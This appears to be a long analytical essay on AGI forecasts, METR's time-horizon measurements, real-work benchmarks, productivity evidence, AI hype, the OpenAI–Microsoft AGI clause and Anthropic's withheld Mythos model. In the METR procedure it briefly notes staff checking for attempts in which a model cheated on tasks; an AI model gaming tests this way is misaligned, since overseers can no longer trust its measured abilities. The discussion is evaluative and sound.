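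The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August, shortly after the GPT-3 demonstrations. It is harder because it includes a physical task, assembling a complicated model car from its instructions. Its median has moved as follows:

| Date of forecast | Median for "general AI" |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 |
| January 2022 | 2055 |
| December 2024 | 2031 |
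| June 2025 | 2033 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |

The figures for 2022 and June 2025 come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), and the latest from a copy of the question saved by Longterm Wiki. The median moved mostly before the end of 2024. It then stayed within a range of about two years, through the disappointment over GPT-5 and the rapid progress in coding agents that followed.

Metaculus' median forecast for AGI has also moved later at times. Two saved versions of the forecast page show a median of April 2030 with 1,499 contributors and July 2032 with 1,741. In the later version, a quarter of the probability fell before December 2027 and another quarter after 2041. A headline such as "forecasters expect AGI in 2032" omits that 14-year range.

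Forecasts of AGI have moved closer, contrary to the old joke that it is always 20 years away. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of historical predictions which found that forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they made the forecast. But the median Metaculus forecast has fallen from 50 years ahead to about six. In surveys of AI researchers, the predicted wait for machines that could do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023.

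### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025, a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how the next few years might go. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's writers, summarises the plot. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at programming in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. The improved AI speeds up research further, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028.

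Readers had some reason to take *AI 2027* seriously. In 2021 the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a forecast of the years to 2026. A colleague of his, writing on Astral Codex Ten, judged it remarkably accurate but also listed its errors. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game *Diplomacy* in 2025, but both came in 2022. He had also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

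The title *AI 2027* misled many people about the forecast. Kokotajlo later explained that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. The most likely single year could still be 2027, even if the median was well after it. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in each of the next two years and smaller chances in many later years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is only 50%.

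At the end of December 2025, the group published a new model with later dates. Kokotajlo wrote that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and put his own forecast at "around 2030". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had pushed back its "doom timeline" and now forecast superintelligence in 2034.

The dates then moved back towards the present. The forecasts are for two different milestones. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The table gives the medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland:

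| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In the April revision, the two forecasters shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5, because new models had continued a fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, a personal judgement based on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group had also found that events were moving about 65% as fast as in its scenario. At that rate, something due 24 months after publication would take 37 months, which still puts the automated coder in 2028.

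*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) made only small changes to the forecast dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had looked for alternatives to METR's time horizons because nobody knows what task length would correspond to an automated coder. They now favoured estimating how much AI was speeding up programmers and extending that trend.

The largest revision came less than three months later. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and on 5 November they estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put events five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up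 by then. Everyone on the team now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They supported this with several calculations. Simple extensions of recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, while their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Nearly all of the calculations use METR's report or Anthropic's figures about its own work, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be too early. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that self-reports might be too optimistic, and that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

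### Patel's reversal and Erdil's 2040

Three days later, Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

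Patel relied partly on METR's report, but his main argument came from mathematics. He accepted the criticism that AI was proving theorems without posing deep new questions, but argued that this matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas AI companies want a method that trains a better model, even if nobody can explain why it works. Trying thousands of combinations of known ideas, which would be tedious in mathematics, would therefore be very valuable in AI.

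This is a good argument about what companies want, but testing an idea in AI is usually slower and more expensive than checking a proof. A new training method may work on a small model and fail on a large one, and finding out can take weeks on scarce chips. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still thought that current models learned poorly on the job. He said he had been arguing for a year and a half that this limits their usefulness, and that it was naive to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. But he had changed his mind about how soon AI researchers could automate their own work, and he expected the remaining weaknesses to disappear after that.

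Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly over whether better AI could keep finding much more efficient ways to use the same chips and data. Kokotajlo put the chance that this would produce an intelligence explosion within about three years at more than 50%. Erdil put it at 10–20%, and his median forecast for the full automation of work was 2040.

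The difference in probability between the two forecasts is modest, though their dates suggest opposite views. Erdil put the chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 at roughly one in five, which would have made him an extreme optimist by the standards of the 2023 survey. Both men agreed that even a one-in-five chance was high enough to need serious preparation.

### Mood or evidence

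Forecasts tend to become more extreme at the same time as the mood, but strong feelings don't show that the forecasts follow the mood, because people also become alarmed when they get alarming evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected some of the alarm that followed METR's report. Kokotajlo was "scared, sad, and angry". Christiano, who had given 4% to an AI solving the hardest Olympiad problem and was now on OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government.

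One test of a forecaster is whether the direction of their revisions is predictable, since someone who expects to have an earlier date next year already has a reason to move the date today. A long series of revisions in the same direction suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly, as the Metaculus community probably did between 2020 and 2024. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved both earlier and later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless accused forecasters of correcting in November for evidence they should have used months earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already describing how fast their work was going. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that others were now overreacting.

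It also helps to compare the size of a revision with the strength of the new evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will take over AI research in 2027. She would expect a report like METR's in 40% of the cases where that is about to happen, but in only 4% of the cases where it isn't. When the report appears, her 20% should rise to:

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.04) ≈ 71%

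A large change of mind can therefore be reasonable. But if she thinks METR could easily have reached the same estimate by mistake, and raises the 4% to 20%, the answer falls to 33%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the report's quality matters so much. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors, so outside forecasters had to decide how much to trust conclusions they could not check. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Mother Jones that the debate most urgently needed more and better evidence.

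Other evidence pointed towards slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. The length of task that OpenAI's models could complete reliably grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Naam had little information about Anthropic, while the AI Futures Project relied heavily on it, so the two sides may partly have been describing different companies. A forecaster following the evidence would have to account for both sets of figures rather than quote whichever one matched the mood.

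A forecast is easiest to test when the forecaster says beforehand what would change it. The AI Futures Project did this better than most by publishing a model that assigned a probability to METR's result before anyone knew it. The project's main milestone is much harder to check because it depends on whether a company would choose AI over the best human researchers if it had to pick. No company has to make that choice, so outsiders could argue in December 2027 about whether the milestone had been reached. Erdil's forecasts for the same year are easier to score. He expects AI that can beat any computer game sold on Steam and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed.

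## Measurements of progress and of practical effect

Many forecasts of AGI depend on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that ordinary benchmarks can't show a trend over many years because models soon score close to the maximum, and researchers then switch to a harder test whose scores aren't comparable. Measuring tasks by human working time puts a ten-second task and an eight-hour task on the same scale.

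### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate.
2. It gives the model the same task six times, with suitable software tools. A program scores each attempt, and staff look for attempts in which the model cheated.
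3. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic curve, which can be written as:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50% whatever the value of k. The table uses k = 1 as an illustration:

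| Time a person needs | Chance of success, 1-hour horizon | Chance of success, 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 87% |
| 27 hours | 4% | 50% |

On this curve, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% ones, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

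A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The model has an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

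The people METR timed were also new to the material, and METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would often need much less time.

### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025 the best public model had a time horizon of about an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. If it had continued to do so, 20 months later it would have reached:

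1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, almost four times the prediction. An increase from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, and METR put the current doubling time at 3.6 months.

The seven-month trend would have reached a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in the middle of 2029, whereas doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours would reach it around September 2027. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already estimated growth of about ten times a year, which is the same rate as doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using much of their computing power for the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

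The figures of one hour and 27 hours come from different sets of tasks. METR replaced its original set in January 2026, but the new one also had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). With so few failures, the 50% point is hard to locate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer set with longer tasks.

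Making such sets of tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

The trend has held up better under scrutiny than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

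*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive than it looked, but it doesn't explain the recent growth, because horizons have been above 30 minutes since March 2025.

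The more serious limit is that METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can score. They involve no colleagues or competitors, and mistakes rarely have consequences. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that, because of this and the small, unrepresentative sample of people METR timed, one can learn "almost nothing" from the graph about whether AI will soon replace office workers. That goes too far, because an agent that can finish a day's programming without help is closer to replacing a programmer than one that can't. But the graph gives no reason to expect the same horizon in other kinds of work, and METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid tasks.

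METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review. The designs had nevertheless improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

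### Tests on real work

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected freelance projects that professionals had completed for pay. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. That averages at least 25 hours and about $580 per project.

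Human evaluators compare the agent's finished files with the professional's. The score is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work that a paying client would accept.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or six projects out of 240. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, equivalent to about 99 projects. Anthropic reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A rise of this size outside programming is strong evidence that the progress is broader than METR's tasks alone can show. But the projects are self-contained, so the client has already written down the problem and never changes the brief partway through. A buyer would also need someone to identify the 59% of results that fell short.

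AI companies have begun to publish data on tasks that their own staff give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of research tasks agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when the task was monitoring a training run, but 35% when it was launching one and 25% when it was writing the code that serves models to users.

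The 50% point for OpenAI's tasks was therefore around two or three hours in October, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Much of that gap could come from how each organisation estimates how long a task takes a person. Naam notes that an expert in the field may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR hired, and OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own work.

The gap is wider for reliable performance. Naam estimates that models reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark projections implied roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam had already adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools, so unfamiliarity and bad instructions can't easily explain all of the difference. In real work, models still fail at a fair number of jobs that would take a person a few minutes.

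In a similar test, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks that its own employees do (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models that ranked highest on its index of general ability, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Programmers, companies and the economy

None of these tests measures how much more people produce when they use AI. METR studied this directly in early 2025 in a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

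The trial tested people on code they knew very well, where they had least to gain from help, and the tools it used are now well out of date. Its more lasting finding is that people can be wrong even about whether AI is saving them time, which is a reason for caution about surveys in which staff, including staff at AI companies, estimate their own gains.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. The experiment therefore tended to miss the work where AI was probably most useful. METR thought developers were likely getting more out of AI than a year earlier, but it couldn't say how much more.

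MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how both figures could be right. Suppose that writing code makes up 36% of the work of releasing a program, and the rest consists of deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the time per release falls to:

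0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

The same people can then produce 1 / 0.77 = 1.30 times as many releases, or 30% more. The 36% share for coding is an assumption chosen to fit, and the extra code may also have been less useful. In this example, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56% if people did the other work at the old pace.

The effect is even harder to find in the economy as a whole. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) separates companies' spending on AI from what AI helps workers produce. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, he estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The first figure is small because companies import most of the equipment. Neither figure includes productivity gains, which Furman believes are beginning to appear, though he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

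Smith (2026), in *Something feels weird about this economy*, points out that US productivity has grown quickly since late 2023, by 2.5–3% a year. AI is unlikely to be the main cause, because the rise began before agents could do much useful work. The biggest change was in manufacturing, and companies were also running their machines for more hours. Four Federal Reserve economists reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They attribute the recent pickup to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it offers little evidence about the models released that autumn.

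### Why scores and effects diverge

Some of the gap between measured progress and practical effect comes from the tests. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of models' programming ability, but OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

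Faulty tests and contamination together make a high score very hard to interpret. If a benchmark's tests reject correct solutions to 15% of its problems, an excellent programmer who had never seen the problems would score about 85%. A model that scored 90% would have to be giving the particular answers that some of the faulty tests accept, perhaps because it had seen them before. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore reflect more contamination rather than greater skill.

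Agents can also pass a test without producing something people can use. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

Reliability matters even when the score is accurate. Suppose that a task takes a person T hours, the AI succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If the AI fails, the person does the task from the beginning. Using it costs c + (1 − p)T hours on average, so it saves time only if:

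c < pT

If an AI succeeds half the time at a task that takes a person four hours, using it saves time only if checking its work takes less than two hours. Checking a picture takes seconds, but finding a subtle error in unfamiliar code can take longer than writing the code. This may partly explain what happened to the developers in METR's trial. If the work goes straight to a customer, nobody checks it, so the AI has to be right nearly every time. In the discussion around Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, one estimate put the success rate needed for such uses at 95% to 99.9%.

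Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientins then both at Princeton, made the fullest case that AI adoption will be slow in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products people build with them, and adoption, which happens only as fast as people and institutions change. Their best-known example is the electrification of factories. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about four decades after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules to slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. They think AI's economic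 effects will take decades.

The history supports them on how slowly organisations change, though it may apply less well to AI. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory, but a company can start using a new model the day it comes out, through software it already has. An agent that can do a whole job also requires less reorganisation than a tool that helps with part of it. But somebody still has to give the agent access to the company's records and take responsibility for its mistakes.

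People who expect rapid change reply that the effects are late. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, made the modest version of this argument, that people need time to fit AI into their work. It is plausible, and Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with it. But without a date, it can be used to excuse any disappointing figure, so people who expect the gains to come later should say when, and in which statistics.

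### What the measurements imply for timelines

The doubling time is the strongest support for short timelines, because it has fallen since 2025 and doesn't depend much on METR's statistical choices. The Remote Labor Index adds support because it includes design and video work, which is very different from the subjects on which companies have concentrated their training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* had found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and warned that it might not extend to other work. OpenAI's data are less favorable, but they still show the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in seven months.

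The results on judgement and reliability favour longer timelines, particularly Hong's test and the very short tasks in Naam's figures. A system can't take over AI research if it can't tell which experiments are worth running. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but said METR's report on it had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the pace depends partly on budgets that can't keep growing at the same rate.

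The small effect on national productivity is consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it because adoption is slow, but it would also occur in the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the wider economy changes late and then very fast. METR's 2025 trial does not distinguish between the two views either, because it tested tools that developers have since replaced.

Firms that already use AI heavily would be a better test. If organisations only need time to adjust, the gap that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found between coding and releases should close quickly in those firms. If it stays wide while the models improve, the limit is more likely to be the work that people still have to do.

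## Who gains from the claims, and how they spread

The economic effects of language models are still hard to find in national statistics, but companies have been raising money on the prospect of AGI for years. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, from investors led by the Japanese company SoftBank, with the stated aim of paying for AGI research. It was the largest funding round by a private technology start-up to that date. Belsunces Gonçalves finds it paradoxical that AGI could attract so much money without an agreed definition, and proposes the theory of "deep hype" to explain it.

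### Deep hype

Ordinary hype surrounds a product or a breakthrough and is short-lived. Deep hype rests on promises to transform civilisation at some unspecified time, so nobody can say when they have failed. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine uncertainties that keep it going. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

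Vague promises help companies raise money because each investor can read their own hopes into them. A company working on AGI can promise medical cures to one investor and cheap labour to another, and can change its plans if either disappoints, whereas a company working on a new kind of insulin can promise only insulin and will struggle to recover if it fails. This flexibility suits venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young, unprofitable companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. Because AGI seems close but not imminent, investors feel they have to act now, and companies don't have to deliver it yet.

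According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Altman and Elon Musk both announced in 2026 that the singularity had arrived, and Gary Marcus objected that none of the executives making such claims had defined the term. Huang's announcement that year that AGI had arrived was equally hard to check.

Many of the claims that caused the most excitement were specific, and other people soon tested them. Musk's deadline for AGI passed. Thomas Bloom corrected the claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, and Carl Brown showed within a month that Devin had not done the job in its video. These claims were ordinary hype or errors. Most forecast dates for AGI have moved closer since 2020, although Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as an "ever-receding" horizon.

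The evidence for the theory also has a weakness. Belsunces Gonçalves analysed public statements by AI leaders, which show what investors heard but not why they invested. Some may have invested because ChatGPT had so many users. The paper also calls AGI a fiction because it "is not technically feasible", but elsewhere describes its feasibility as disputed.

Visible progress in existing products makes the promise of AGI more credible. A genuine, checkable result, such as o3's score on ARC-AGI-1, can make a vague promise more believable even when it is weak evidence for that promise.

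### When the word AGI had a price

The clearest case of AGI having a cash value involves Microsoft, an established company, rather than venture capital. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's court case against Altman. It defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*.

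OpenAI said in 2023 that the six members of its non-profit board would decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI. Altman and Brockman were both on that board. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that giving a board this decision was unusual but probably legal. He also said a "big dispute" was possible, because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict with the non-profit's mission.

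The charter's definition was too vague to settle such a dispute. A 2023 agreement between the two companies added a financial test, which The Information reported in December 2024. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, so the test seemed to protect Microsoft for years. But because the test required only the ability to earn the money, OpenAI could have argued that a new system met it long before the profits arrived.

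According to a Wall Street Journal report that Futurism summarised, OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI when they released a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. This gave Microsoft reason to worry about the AGI clause in its contract with OpenAI. Some Microsoft executives had always considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but the company agreed to it because it was so far behind in AI in 2019.

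In October 2025 the companies moved the final decision to an independent panel of experts, which would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) listed what would end once the panel did so:

- OpenAI's payments to Microsoft of a share of its revenue.
- Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service.
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

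Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its share of OpenAI's revenue was roughly 20%, or about $2 billion of every $10 billion, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel verifying any claim of AGI or what criteria it would use.

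The panel never had to decide, because the companies amended the deal again on 27 April 2026, two months after announcing that the definition and process were unchanged. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would now continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead. When reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that September asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman confirmed that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

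Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* finds it suspicious that Brockman's welcome to the "AGI era" came only 129 days after OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft. But the old contract gave OpenAI a much stronger financial reason to declare AGI, because a verified declaration would have ended its payments to Microsoft. OpenAI made no such declaration when doing so was worth billions of dollars. The new deal did, however, let Brockman use the word without starting a legal fight.

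Tech Trenches makes a better point when it notes that OpenAI launched Astra with many published scores but none for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations and comes closer to the charter's definition of AGI than most benchmarks. Readers would have learned more from a high GDPval score than from Brockman's opinion, although it would not have proved that Astra was AGI.

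### How a claim changes as it spreads

Brockman had presented his view of Astra as personal, but the headline of Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, attributed his words to the company, and Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI claimed Astra marked the arrival of AGI. Both outlets had a basis for this, since Brockman is OpenAI's president and was speaking at its press briefing. But a reader who saw only the headlines would have thought OpenAI had made the formal declaration that Brockman avoided.

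Critics' claims change in the same way. Most people learned of the $100 billion test second-hand, because The Information's report was behind a paywall. The test requires only the ability to earn the money, but Belsunces Gonçalves repeats it as a rule that OpenAI will reach AGI by "generating at least $100 billion in profits". This version makes the companies look more cynical and is easier to remember.

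*An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a study of 760 articles published over eight months by six British news outlets, suggests that journalists depend heavily on companies for news about AI. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen at Oxford's Reuters Institute found that nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organisations cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates GPT-3, so it can't show whom reporters quote about language models. Its source counts also don't show whether the articles treated those sources sceptically.

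Companies have an advantage over outside experts because they choose the launch date, brief reporters beforehand and supply the test scores. Independent researchers may need weeks to check the claims, as Brown did with the Devin video.

### Warnings as advertising

Companies can also attract attention by warning about their products. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims but presents them as threats instead of promises. If an advertiser says its software can control what people buy, a critic who warns that the software controls people's minds is helping to sell it. Vinsel was writing mainly about academics and journalists, but people now make the same charge against AI companies that describe their own models as dangerous.

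Belsunces Gonçalves makes a similar argument about "wishful worries", imagined threats that distract people from urgent problems. One of the paper's examples is Worldcoin, another company Altman co-founded, which offers a digital identity system for a world full of AI. Altman can therefore warn about a problem that one of his companies may create and another promises to solve.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, often faces this charge. When he published a long essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, Quartz described the warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". In June he called for mandatory government testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of marketing, or of seeking strict rules to protect Anthropic's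 lead. Such rules could help a large company that can afford to comply with them, whether or not they are needed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The first group included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. The announcement resembled OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019 and drew similar suspicion. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a doubter who accused Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden" and complained that outsiders could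 not evaluate the model.

Anthropic claimed a leap in two skills, finding flaws in software and exploiting them. Finding a flaw may mean noticing a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory, while exploiting it means working out exactly what input would let an attacker take control. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each skill.

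Epoch AI measured exploitation by combining about 15 benchmarks into one index and comparing Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI found that they had reached this view in good faith, because they had used scores from an earlier version of Mythos Preview or from benchmarks on which both models were close to the maximum.

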